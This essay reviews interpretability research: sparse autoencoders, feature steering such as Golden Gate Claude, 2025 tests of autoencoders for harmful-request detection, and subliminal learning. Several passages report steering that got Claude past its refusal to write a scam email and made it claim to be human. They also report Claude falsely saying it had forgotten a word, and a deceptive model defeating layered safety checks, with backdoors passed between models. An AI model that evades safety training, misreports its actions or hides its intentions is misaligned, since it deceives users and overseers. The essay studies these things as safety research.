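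This establishes that when the feature is strongly active, the input usually refers to the bridge. It is harder to show that the feature is active whenever the input refers to the bridge, and Templeton and colleagues said they had not found a rigorous way to measure this at scale. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope*, a page for the public, describes a feature as a detector that lights up whenever the AI recognises a specific concept, which assumes what Templeton and colleagues could not measure.

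The researchers also needed to check that the features weren't just copies of individual neurons, which they could have studied without a dictionary. In a random sample from the smallest dictionary, 82% of features had no neuron in any earlier layer with a correlation above 0.3. Claude also wrote explanations for 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then used them to predict activations it hadn't seen. Its predictions were significantly better for the features. This is the strongest evidence that features are a better unit of analysis than neurons, because the researchers did not choose the examples.

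### Golden Gate Claude

About nine minutes in, the notes reach steering, with examples from Claude and Gemma. To steer Claude, Templeton and colleagues split each list of activations into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the leftover error. They set one feature to a chosen value, kept the error as it was, and let the rest of the model run. Because the reconstruction is a sum, this comes to

new x = x + (v − fᵢ)dᵢ

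where v is the chosen value. The researchers applied the change at every token. To produce the model that identified as the Golden Gate Bridge, which Welch had mentioned in his AlexNet video, they set the bridge feature to ten times its highest normal activation. Anthropic then let the public talk to this version for a limited time, and Willison called it "absurdly fun and weird".

In the formula, the rest of the reconstruction cancels out, so the new activations depend on one direction and the current value of one feature. The demonstration doesn't make this visible. Steering would work equally well if the other 34 million dictionary entries were useless. It is good evidence that this direction influences what Claude writes about, but no evidence that the dictionary as a whole explains Claude.

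The intervention is also unnaturally strong. The researchers usually had to push a feature beyond its normal range to get interesting results, perhaps because related features would normally be active at the same time. When they set a feature to about 100 times its normal maximum, Claude tended to produce nonsense, such as the same token over and over. Researchers may therefore learn little from these experiments about what a feature does at its usual level.

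Two less famous experiments are more informative than the one with the bridge feature, which predictably made the model talk about bridges. The dictionary contained a feature that was active for functions that add numbers, including functions that did so only by calling another function. When the researchers increased this feature's activation while Claude was reading code that multiplied 1 by 2, Claude answered 3, the specific wrong answer that the feature's label predicted, and explained that the function returned a sum.

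In the other experiment, the researchers removed features instead of exaggerating them. They gave Claude the sentence "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels" and compared the probabilities of "sad" and "happy" as the next word. They then set each active feature to zero and measured the change. The two most influential features represented sadness and a desire to be alone. Removing an already active feature tests its role in ordinary processing, although a single sentence is only a small sample of that processing.

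Earlier steering results had been less consistent. Conmy and Nanda at Google DeepMind found that a single anger feature steered GPT-2 XL, an old OpenAI model, better than an existing method did, but their results for weddings were mixed. Templeton and colleagues compared a few features with directions they had calculated from the same small sets of examples, and in most cases only the features steered the model as intended. They acknowledged that they had not rigorously compared their features with other steering methods.

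### Does steering mean control?

The notes describe steering as direct control over a model's behaviour. Templeton and colleagues report that steering changed Claude's demeanour, stated goals and biases, but they chose their examples and did not measure how often steering fails, so their results do not show that it controls behaviour reliably.

Causing a behaviour is also easier than preventing one. Raising one feature was enough to make Claude produce an error message for a program without a bug, and making the same feature strongly negative led Claude to ignore a real bug. But the researchers suspected that many other features represented other kinds of errors. Similarly, someone who wanted to stop a model from deceiving people would have to find every feature relevant to deception, using a dictionary known to be incomplete.

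Steering can also get around safety training. Instruction tuning had taught Claude to refuse to write an email asking for money, and it normally did. With a feature for scam emails set to ten times its maximum, it wrote one that asked for a million dollars. Lowering a feature related to AI assistants made Claude claim to be a person. These results are a reason to secure access to a model's activations and to study them.

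The example most encouraging for safety is about honesty. The researchers asked Claude to forget a word, which it can't do, and Claude claimed that it had. A feature for inner conflict was active just before its answer. When they raised the feature to twice its maximum, Claude repeated the word and explained that it could not forget. A feature for openness and honesty had a similar effect. The researchers had not expected inner conflict to be relevant, so they might have missed the idea without the dictionary. They tested only one prompt and presented the result as a case study.

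Steering remains a popular way to explain features. Google DeepMind's announcement *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), published a year after the video, illustrates it with a model that starts talking like a pirate. A model that describes itself as a bridge or talks like a pirate is entertaining and easy to understand, but such demonstrations favor concepts with obvious effects. A feature that helps a model keep track of a long argument would be at least as important and much harder to show.

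### What counts as dark matter

There is good evidence that Claude contains dark matter in Olah's sense. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary.

Rare concepts are the most likely to lack a feature of their own. The researchers searched for features representing chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and compared the results with how often each word appeared in the training text. A concept was as likely as not to have its own feature if it appeared slightly less often than once in N tokens, where N was the number of working features. For the largest dictionary, N was about 12 million. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working features.

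Increasing the number of working features from 12 million to a billion would require a dictionary 83 times larger. The researchers expected the amount of training data to grow in proportion to the dictionary, and training compute is roughly proportional to the number of features multiplied by the amount of data. The larger dictionary would therefore need about 83², or 7,000, times as much compute, even if the share of dead entries did not rise. Templeton and colleagues concluded that extracting all of Claude's features with existing methods would take far more compute than training Claude had.

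Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably "orders of magnitude short" of finding all the features. Taken literally, this means they had found no more than about 1%. A more exact percentage would have no basis, because they had no estimate of the total and weren't sure that a total was the right way to think about it.

One reason for their doubt is that features split into more specific ones as the dictionary grows. The smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven. A larger dictionary might divide these again. A concept without its own feature can also still be present in the reconstruction. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. The missing London boroughs may therefore be partly a result of how the dictionary divides concepts into features.

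Other researchers use "dark matter" differently. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, published two months before the video, it means the variance in activations that the autoencoder fails to explain. *Decoding Dark Matter*, from November 2024, is about rare concepts, which is closer to the meaning in the notes. The variance definition fits the astronomy analogy better, because astronomers can estimate how much dark matter there is from its gravity without knowing what it consists of. Researchers can likewise measure unexplained variance, but they have no independent measurement of the number of features.

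The distinction matters because more features might not remove all of the error. Suppose the dictionary lacks an entry for a concept with direction d, and the concept is present with strength s. The error then includes s × d. If other features interfere little, the dot product of x and d gives s, so a linear function of x should be able to predict this part of the error.

*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that about half of the error, and over 90% of the variation in its size, could be predicted this way. The remaining, nonlinear part seemed to contain fewer undiscovered features, and new autoencoders trained on it did worse. When the researchers inserted reconstructions into the model, the nonlinear part still caused a proportional share of the increase in the model's loss. A better procedure for choosing feature activations reduced the nonlinear part only very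 slightly, and using the outputs of autoencoders from earlier layers reduced it more.

They also found that larger autoencoders mostly did poorly on the same passages as smaller ones. If size were the only problem, one might expect a larger dictionary to fix some of the worst cases and leave others. The result doesn't prove that any error is permanent, but it makes the simplest reading of Olah's analogy less likely. In that reading, everything dark is a feature that someone will find with a bigger dictionary.

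A single sparse autoencoder misses some of a model's workings. Templeton and colleagues believed that models spread many features over several layers, so an autoencoder trained on a middle layer can't capture the parts that later layers add. Superposition may also occur within attention heads.

### A puzzle with impressive partial answers

Welch presents opacity mainly as an open puzzle. The notes describe substantial progress by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in extracting understandable features, but the title and the early comparison with dark matter emphasise what is missing. Unlike the title of his video on scaling laws, this title refers to a real limitation and uses a leading researcher's own terms for it.

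The video compares well with other accounts of the same research. *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, begins by saying that Anthropic has identified how Claude Sonnet represents millions of concepts. This counts every dictionary entry as an identified concept, although most entries in the largest dictionary were dead and people had closely examined only a tiny fraction of the rest.

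The notes suggest that Welch says little about danger. They mention safety in connection with instruction tuning and steering, but not the features for deception, power-seeking and biological weapons that Templeton and colleagues discuss at length. Leaving these features out would avoid a common misunderstanding. As the researchers point out, knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different, and a model trained on countless stories about betrayal will naturally represent betrayal. But these features are also the reason Anthropic paid for the work. Lieberum and colleagues likewise hoped Gemma Scope would make more ambitious safety research easier.

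The notes stop at steering, so they don't record how Welch ends the video, which affects what viewers take from it. Seeing a chatbot's personality change when someone changes one number can make a model look like a machine with labelled dials. Templeton and colleagues follow their demonstrations with a long list of limitations, including missing features, shrinkage and no reliable way to judge a dictionary. They did not yet know how useful the features would be in practice, and when other researchers tested this in 2025, the results were often disappointing.

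## 2025: researchers reassess sparse autoencoders and their use for safety

Until the end of 2024, researchers mostly judged sparse autoencoders by how accurately they reproduced a model's activations and how well people could understand their features. In 2025, several teams tested whether autoencoders let people do anything better than they could with simpler methods, and found that they usually didn't. The first of these results came out about a month after Welch's video on dark matter, and by spring one of the method's main developers had moved on to other work.

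### Asking works better than steering

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared a dozen methods on each of two tasks, detecting a concept in a model's activations and steering the model towards it. They used two Gemma 2 models with the Gemma Scope dictionaries. They tested 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels at two layers of each model.

For each concept, an OpenAI model wrote responses that expressed it, and Gemma wrote ordinary responses that did not. The methods could learn from 144 of these examples, which cost less than a cent to generate. About 72 others were used to test the methods, including some that used a related word in a different sense.

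One of the simplest competitors, difference in means, requires only two averages:

w = average activations with the concept − average activations without it

To detect the concept in a new list of activations x, a researcher takes the dot product of x and w. To steer the model, they add a multiple of w to x.

The detection score is the probability that a random passage with the concept ranks above a random passage without it. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. Steering scores range from 0 to 2.

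| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen using the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

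Much of the failure at detecting concepts came from the labels. The feature that Neuronpedia had labelled with a concept ranked a pair of passages correctly about 70% of the time. When Wu and colleagues picked whichever feature best separated the training examples, the figure rose to 92%. But counting words did almost as well without looking inside the model, partly because passages written by a language model contain telltale words.

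Choosing a better detector did not improve steering. An AI judge rated each steered response from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes it zero. A model that talks fluently about a bridge instead of answering the question therefore scores zero, even though this behavior made Golden Gate Claude entertaining. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept and found that, with every method they tested, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions.

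To steer by prompting, they had another language model write an instruction to include the concept, and put it before the user's request. Someone who wants Gemma to mention a bridge should therefore just ask it to. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, object that this comparison can seem unfair because developers train these models to follow instructions. That doesn't matter to a user who only wants the result, but a researcher learns nothing from a prompt about how the model represents bridges.

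Wu and colleagues acknowledged that Neuronpedia's automatic labels tend to describe single words and miss more abstract meanings. Jørgensen and Hansen tried to fix this with posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They matched a feature to a tag if the feature was active in posts with that tag and mostly inactive in others. They kept the 50 best matches and steered Gemma with each feature at 20 strengths. On several forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but still worse than prompting.

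This comparison is somewhat generous to autoencoders. The LoRA scores come from the original, often awkward concepts, whereas the new concepts are simple topics that the dictionary already represented well. Prompting also scored higher on the new topics, which suggests that they were easier. Still, when Jørgensen and Hansen looked only at how well a response included the concept, the gap between steering and prompting mostly closed. Gemma Scope evidently contains features that steer well, and poor labels had hidden some of them. But finding them took labelled data, and the appeal of autoencoders was that they didn't need any.

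### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

The next test came from the group that had built Gemma Scope. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported an attempt to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including ones in disguise. They compared autoencoders with a linear probe, which calculates

score = w·x + b

from a model's activations x. Training on labelled examples sets w and b. A sparse probe does the same with the autoencoder's feature activations, but may use only a few of them.

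The team expected the sparse probe to work better than a linear probe on unfamiliar requests. A linear probe can use any accidental difference between harmful and harmless examples, such as punctuation. A probe limited to a handful of meaningful features should be less prone to this mistake.

The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 prompts. They added jailbreaks, wording designed to get past a model's safety training, to some harmful prompts. They also made some dangerous-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and ways of making dangerous-looking prompts harmless that the probes had not seen in training.

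The linear probe scored 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the final test, measured on the same scale as the detection scores in *AxBench*. A probe with a single feature could not fit the training examples. A probe with about 20 features did well on prompts like those in training but clearly worse on new prompts, the opposite of what the team had expected.

Smith and colleagues tested whether the training data explained the gap. Gemma Scope's autoencoders had not been trained on the model's own conversations, so the researchers trained them further on chat data, which closed about half the gap. They also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations. Its score was only 0.002 lower on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The reconstructions had lost information about harm, so some of the dark matter described in the previous section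 was useful for safety.

The team could not tell why the sparse probes failed. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the concepts that Gemma uses, or the dictionary may lack some of the relevant concepts. An autoencoder can also have features for accidental patterns, and nothing in particular would keep a sparse probe from using them. In hindsight, the researchers weren't sure that even a perfect autoencoder should do better in this comparison.

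One failure of this kind would not count for much, but it fitted a pattern. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested sparse probes on many datasets. According to Smith and colleagues, these probes won only rarely, when the labels contained many errors or possibly when there was very little data. Other apparent advantages also disappeared. Autoencoders seemed good at spotting accidental correlations and low-quality data, until Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results with simpler tools. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they describe this happening again and again, which discouraged them because "we really wanted SAEs to win". (SAE is the usual abbreviation for sparse autoencoder.)

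Neel Nanda was involved in both studies and in Gemma Scope. These critics spent years developing sparse autoencoders, so they are unlikely to be prejudiced against them. They may still have chosen tasks that don't suit the method, as Smith and colleagues admit.

The DeepMind team lowered the priority of its basic research on sparse autoencoders. They thought the field had probably invested too much in the method and that it was unlikely to transform interpretability soon, if ever. They did not call it useless or rule out returning to it.

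### Good scores from random networks

A third result concerned the automatic scores for features, which measure how well an AI model's explanation of a feature predicts when the feature is active. A high score is supposed to mean that the autoencoder has found something interpretable.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested what happens when a model has learned nothing. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same average and spread. They also used the models' weights from before training. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise for every token, so that even a repeated word produced a different input each time.

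They trained autoencoders on all these versions and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A Llama model wrote an explanation of each feature, then read passages with certain tokens marked and judged whether the marks showed where the feature was active.

For the largest Pythia, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed close to chance. The smallest random models scored relatively low, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that the scores distinguished trained one-layer models from random ones. The overlap seems to grow with model size, so the problem is most serious for the large models people care about.

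A random network can have understandable features because it receives understandable input. Each token enters the network as a fixed list of numbers, and the random weights transform that list in a consistent way. One feature in an untrained Pythia model was active on the word "papers". This feature was easy to explain and predict, but the network had not learned anything about papers.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. Their measure was entropy:

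entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on the first token, p₂ the share on the second, and so on. A feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has ln 8, or 2.08. In the trained models, but not the random ones, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, as one would expect if later features represent broader ideas. The trained models did have more abstract features, but the standard scores did not detect them.

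This weakens one of the better arguments from 2024, when Templeton and colleagues showed that Claude could explain features more successfully than it could explain neurons. The comparison is still valid because the features and neurons came from the same trained model, but a good explanation no longer shows that a feature reflects something the model learned. The objection applies less to steering experiments, because a random network produces only nonsense and so has no behaviour to steer.

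Videos usually present a feature by showing its label and the passages that activate it most. The "papers" feature would look convincing if shown this way.

### Repairs and remaining uses

Sharkey and colleagues had already explained in January 2025 why autoencoders might disappoint in practice. When OpenAI replaced some of GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% as much compute. Under the 2020 scaling law, a tenfold cut in compute raises the loss by about 12%, so an explanation based only on those features would describe a noticeably worse model.

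Another problem is feature absorption. A dictionary might have one feature for words that begin with "e" and another for "elephant". Both should be active on "elephant", but the sparsity penalty favours using only one, so the autoencoder can include the first-letter information in the elephant feature. The other feature is then active on every word beginning with "e" except "elephant". Its label looks correct, and someone who relies on it will not know about the exception. A feature for deception with exceptions like this could miss some of the deception it was meant to detect.

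Smith and colleagues considered Matryoshka autoencoders a promising response to absorption. These nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, and each smaller dictionary has to work without the larger ones' extra entries. A general feature in a smaller dictionary therefore has to cover even the cases that a more specific feature, found only in a larger dictionary, would otherwise absorb.

The DeepMind team also worked on features that are active too often to mean anything specific. Their standard penalty counts only the average number of active features. It makes no distinction between ten features that are each active on 2% of tokens and a set in which one is active on 20% and the other nine never are. Both average 0.2 active features per token. Adding the squares of the frequencies separates them:

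10 × 0.02² = 0.004

0.20² = 0.04

The team largely eliminated such features by using a penalty with a squared term, which slightly increased reconstruction error. The remaining features were about as interpretable as before, or slightly more so. These are improvements, but neither shows that autoencoders can now beat linear probes at detecting harmful requests.

Another reply is that researchers had tested autoencoders on the wrong kind of task. *Position* (2025) distinguishes tasks that start from a known concept from tasks meant to discover unknown ones. In *AxBench*, which tests the first kind, someone has already chosen a concept, such as bridges, and can collect examples of it. A hospital that wants to find out what in its records predicts an illness has the second kind of task, because it does not yet know what to collect. According to *Position*, autoencoders are especially good at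 the second kind, and the negative results concern only the first.

While preparing the data for DeepMind's own experiment, the researchers looked at which features best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, and noticed one that responded to question marks. All the questions were in the harmless set. They corrected this and similar flaws before training the probes, and the corrections may have improved the linear probe's results too. The team doubted that they would have noticed the problem using linear probes alone, but Kantamneni and colleagues found comparable flaws by reading the passages that a linear probe scored highest.

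Auditing is the application closest to safety. Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* describes an exercise in which one team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a hidden flaw and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Searching the training data by meaning also worked well, so the exercise does not show that investigators needed an autoencoder. Autoencoders could plausibly be useful for discovery, but their supporters have to show that autoencoders find things that a careful search with simpler tools would miss.

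### Can interpretability make AI safe?

Amodei published his essay in April 2025, a month after DeepMind's report. He argues that many of the risks of AI follow from opacity. If developers can't see how a model works, they can't predict harmful behaviour well enough to rule it out, and they can't rely on asking the model if they worry that it might lie. They can also find jailbreaks only by trying them, whereas understanding the model's internals might let them block whole classes at once. He says opacity also makes it hard to judge how serious the danger is, because nobody can observe a model planning to deceive people.

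He wants something like an MRI scan for AI that would reveal faults such as tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, treat it and scan it again. He is encouraged by recent progress, especially circuit tracing, a method for following how features influence one another.

In the main text he doesn't discuss the disappointing results with autoencoders, and one of his figures is too favourable. He reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and estimates that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Excluding dead features, Anthropic found about 12 million, which is about 1% of a billion rather than 3%.

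Amodei's own timetable is also a problem for his argument. He would bet strongly that interpretability will reach the standard of an MRI between 2030 and 2035, but he also thinks that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. If both guesses are right, interpretability will reach that standard at least three years too late. Amodei recognizes this, which is why he calls for more researchers, transparency rules and export controls to gain time. Anthropic's nearer goal is for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

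Nanda responded to this line of thought in May 2025 with *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He agrees that interpretability is worth pursuing but disagrees that it is the only route to reliable safety. He doesn't expect either interpretability or tests of a model's behaviour to provide high confidence that a very capable model isn't deceptive. He recommends using interpretability as one of several imperfect layers of defence.

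The research on sparse autoencoders supports his caution. If a safety inspector finds no active feature for deception, the feature might still be in the part of the activations that the autoencoder doesn't explain, or feature absorption might have hidden it.

Nanda's proposal to use several layers of checks is more realistic than relying on one perfect scan, but its value depends on how different the layers are. If three checks fail independently and each misses one deceptive model in five, all three together miss one in 125. But a model that deliberately hides its intentions might defeat all of them for the same reason, and the combination would then be little better than a single check.

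In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue that the aim of mechanistic interpretability is itself mistaken. A large model is a complex system, and they doubt that anyone can compress its behaviour into a few mechanisms that a person can understand. They would rather work from the top down, starting with broad patterns in a model's activations and learning to monitor or change them without first explaining every part.

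The 2025 tests support part of this view. Linear probes and difference in means both start from a concept that people already have, and both beat autoencoders at detection. But working from the top down doesn't guarantee success. Hendrycks also helped develop linear artificial tomography, a top-down method that *AxBench* included. It scored 0.712 for detection, just above the autoencoder's 0.695, and 0.127 for steering, below the autoencoder's 0.165. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 also show that people can sometimes explain a mechanism well enough to rebuild it, though no one has done anything comparable for a whole language model.

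The disagreement matters most for dangers that nobody has seen yet. A probe for harmful requests works because people can write thousands of them as examples. Amodei says there is no solid evidence of models deceiving people or seeking power in real-world conditions, so a probe for deception has to learn from staged examples. It may then detect the staging and miss real deception. Smith and colleagues mention that Apollo Research, a safety organisation, found linear probes better than autoencoders at detecting deceptive behaviour too, but such tests have the same limitation. If autoencoders can find unknown concepts, they would be most valuable for detecting these unseen dangers, but their performance there is also hardest to measure.

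The DeepMind team has responded by choosing problems on which it can measure progress. Smith and colleagues had already argued that researchers don't need to find a model's true concepts, if such things exist, as long as an approximate account is useful. They planned to study the effects of further training, models deliberately made deceptive, and models that reason at length. In December 2025, Nanda and his colleagues turned this into a general programme in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They had moved from trying to reverse engineer models completely to working on concrete safety problems, using tests to check whether their work was helping.

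This approach helps researchers avoid spending years refining a tool without checking whether it is useful. Its weakness is that a team may favour problems with convenient tests over those without, such as preventing a model from hiding its intentions. DeepMind continued to work on autoencoders and released Gemma Scope 2 the same month.

By May 2026, even defenders of sparse autoencoders made modest claims for them. Jørgensen and Hansen called their paper only a partial rebuttal of *AxBench*, wrote that the early optimism had faded, and described steering as "controlled damage" to a model. They recommended autoencoders mainly to researchers who want to understand models, and considered steering less suitable for commercial products.

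### What this means for the 2024 videos

Sanderson and Welch made their videos in 2024, before these results were published. Their explanations of superposition and of how an autoencoder works are still correct, and Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge demonstration is still genuine, but the expectations viewers took from the videos now seem less justified.

Sanderson recommended autoencoders as a way to extract a model's "true features". By March 2025, Smith and colleagues thought autoencoders were clearly far from finding a definitive set of concepts, and doubted that such a set existed.

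For Welch's video, the main change concerns steering, which the machine-generated notes describe as direct control over a model's behaviour. In a fair comparison on 500 concepts per layer, asking a chatbot to mention a concept worked much better than steering it. Someone who has watched a steered chatbot claim to be a bridge would hardly guess this. Welch's emphasis on dark matter, the features and information that autoencoders miss, has held up better, because what they miss turned out to matter for a real task.

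In the Rational Animations video, Frost spent only a few seconds on experiments in which researchers read an answer directly from a model's activations. This general approach, which includes linear probes, did better in the 2025 tests than autoencoders, which received much more attention on YouTube. Probes are harder to film because a probe that detects harmful requests produces only a single number, rather than the jokes a steered model produces.

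Neither 3Blue1Brown nor Welch Labs appears to have published a note or follow-up about the 2025 results. Sanderson did correct his graph of nearly perpendicular directions in the written version of his lesson, so he is willing to acknowledge errors. A change in researchers' opinion is different, because the original video contains no false statement to correct. But people keep watching these videos for years, and the channels could add to the descriptions that sparse autoencoders have since done worse than simpler methods on several practical tests.

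## Late 2025: Welch Labs on subliminal learning and on grokking

Welch Labs' *These Numbers Can Make AI Dangerous [Subliminal Learning]* (2025) came out on 4 September, and *The most complex model we actually understand* followed in December. Both videos use very small networks to explain something about large ones. Only machine-made notes describe the September video in any detail, and they don't preserve Welch's wording or caveats. For the December video, there is also a repost of his own description, with three technical notes.

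### A preference passed on through numbers

Developers often use distillation, in which one model, the student, is trained to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. This can produce a small model that performs about as well as a large one. Subliminal learning is an unexpected side effect. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Cloud and colleagues showed that a student can inherit a trait of its teacher from data unrelated to the trait. For example, if a teacher that favours owls generates sequences of numbers, a student trained on those numbers comes to favour owls too.

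Subliminal learning works only if the teacher and student share a base model. The notes on the Welch Labs video suggest that Welch first presents this as a need for matching models, then discusses an exception involving GPT-4.1 and what is probably GPT-4o. The exception suggests that the two models must start from the same initialisation, the random weights a network has before training, which is possible even if they have different names.

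Welch also covers subliminal learning in networks that classify handwritten digits. These networks have extra outputs that don't stand for any digit. A student network trained to copy only its teacher's extra outputs also gains some ability to recognise digits. Hidden meanings in language can't explain this, because the networks don't process language.

### Why copying one output changes another

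A network with three weights is enough to show the effect:

main output = u × w × input

extra output = v × w × input

The two outputs share the weight w. Suppose the input is always 1 and all three weights start at 1. Training the teacher to give a main output of 1.44 raises w and u equally, because each has the same influence, until both are 1.2. The extra output rises to 1.2 as a result, although nobody trained it. A student with the same starting weights then learns to copy only the extra output, which raises w and v equally:

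| | w | u | v | Main output | Extra output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared starting point | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Teacher | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.44 | 1.2 |
| Student | 1.095 | 1 | 1.095 | 1.095 | 1.2 |

The student's main output has moved about a fifth of the way towards the teacher's, even though the student was never trained on that output. A second student that starts with w and v at −1 and u at 1 has the same initial extra output as the first, but its main output is −1. Copying the teacher's extra output changes w and v to −1.095, so the main output also becomes −1.095, which is further from the teacher's.

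According to the notes, Welch goes through a mathematical proof that training couples the student's weights to the teacher's. The core of such an argument is short. Let Δ be the small difference between the teacher's weights and the shared starting weights, and let g list how sensitive an output is to each weight on some particular input. At the start, the student's output differs from the teacher's by

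teacher's output − student's output ≈ g·Δ

A small training step to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights by a positive multiple of (g·Δ)g. The dot product of that movement with Δ measures how far it goes in the teacher's direction:

(g·Δ)g·Δ = (g·Δ)²

Because a square is never negative, copying the teacher on any input will, to a first approximation, either bring the student closer to the teacher or have no effect in that direction. This is why the data can be irrelevant. If the student starts from different weights, the gap between the outputs no longer equals g·Δ, so the guarantee doesn't hold.

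The guarantee covers only one small step and doesn't specify how large the effect will be. It also assumes that the student is trained on the teacher's exact outputs, whereas a student trained on written numbers receives only the tokens sampled from the teacher.

Some influence may also reach students with other starting weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) used a small Pythia model and 102 teachers trained to prefer dogs. The strength of a teacher's preference explained 74% of the variance in how its students ranked for picking up that preference. For six students trained with other random seeds, including three with different weight seeds, it explained 12 to 44%. If these six had picked up nothing, it should have explained none of the variance. But the percentages measure only how predictable the transfer was, so the transfer itself may have been very small.

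### Entangled tokens

The notes end with a rival explanation, token entanglement, which other researchers proposed within weeks of the original paper. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final list of numbers with a direction for that token. The model has far more tokens than dimensions, so these directions overlap, as features do in superposition.

Suppose the directions for "owl" and for the number 512 have length 1 and a dot product of 0.1. Pushing the final list along the owl direction until the score for "owl" rises by 5 also raises the score for 512 by 0.5. That makes 512 about 1.65 times (e^0.5) as likely relative to a token whose score stays the same. A teacher model that favors owls would therefore write 512 slightly too often, and a student model that learned to do the same would raise its score for "owl".

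Entanglement also explains why the models must be related, because another base model would have different directions. The need for a shared base model therefore doesn't favor either this account or the argument from weights. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested entanglement more directly, using preferences passed through number sequences. Entanglement had a causal effect, but it was small and did not appear to be the main one.

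Most of the effect may come from divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* recounts that hiding these positions from the student mostly removes the transfer. It also describes a third result, in which the student learns a direction in its activations that resembles a steering vector for the teacher's trait. These findings are compatible with the argument from weights, which explains why imitation moves a student towards its teacher but not which tokens contribute most. Welch was right to include entanglement, but it now looks like a smaller part of the explanation than it may have in September 2025.

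### Does the title fit?

The numbers can pass on a harmful trait only if the teacher model already has it and the student model is closely related to the teacher. The title leaves out both conditions, though a developer who trains a new model on the outputs of a related one may well meet the second.

The title still refers to a real danger. A preference for owls is harmless, but *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* lists backdoors (hidden triggers for some behaviour) among the traits researchers have passed on this way. A developer can't solve the problem by deleting mentions of the unwanted trait from the data, because the data contain none.

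The experiments with favourite animals are weaker evidence of danger than they look. A student that names owls more often may have acquired its teacher's preference, or it may just have become more likely to bring up owls. The same paper points out that these experiments can't be used to distinguish these explanations, because the teachers always favour the animal in question. The distinction would matter a great deal for a harmful trait, since a model can mention poison often without being inclined to poison anyone.

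Researchers have since recovered a teacher's trait from its training data, and others have identified one from the changes in the student's weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, the average length of a teacher's number sequences predicted the trait's transfer slightly better than the strength of the teacher's preference did. Training had changed when the teachers stopped writing, so stronger teachers wrote shorter sequences, a difference that could be measured without understanding any of the models.

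The title exaggerates less than *AI can't cross this line and we don't know why*. It also ties the danger to opacity, because people can read every number in the data without seeing how they will affect a student model. Judging by the notes, Welch spends much of the video on the mechanism and warns against interpreting AI behaviour in human terms, so the video is probably less alarming than its title.

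### Arithmetic on a clock with 113 hours

The December video is about grokking, in which a network suddenly succeeds on unseen examples long after it has memorised its training examples. According to the video's notes, a researcher at OpenAI discovered it in 2021 by leaving a model to train over a holiday. Welch tried to check this story with the team.

The task is addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock. Sums start again from 0 when they reach 113, so 50 + 80 gives 17 instead of 130. Welch relies mainly on *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), in which Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied a single-layer transformer. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training example right but failed on unseen pairs until about 10,000 passes through the training data.

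The network receives each number as a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position for that number. Its first set of weights therefore works as a lookup table, in which training can store any value for each of the 113 numbers. It comes to store cosines and sines. For one of Welch's waves, the values for x are

cos(8πx/113) and sin(8πx/113)

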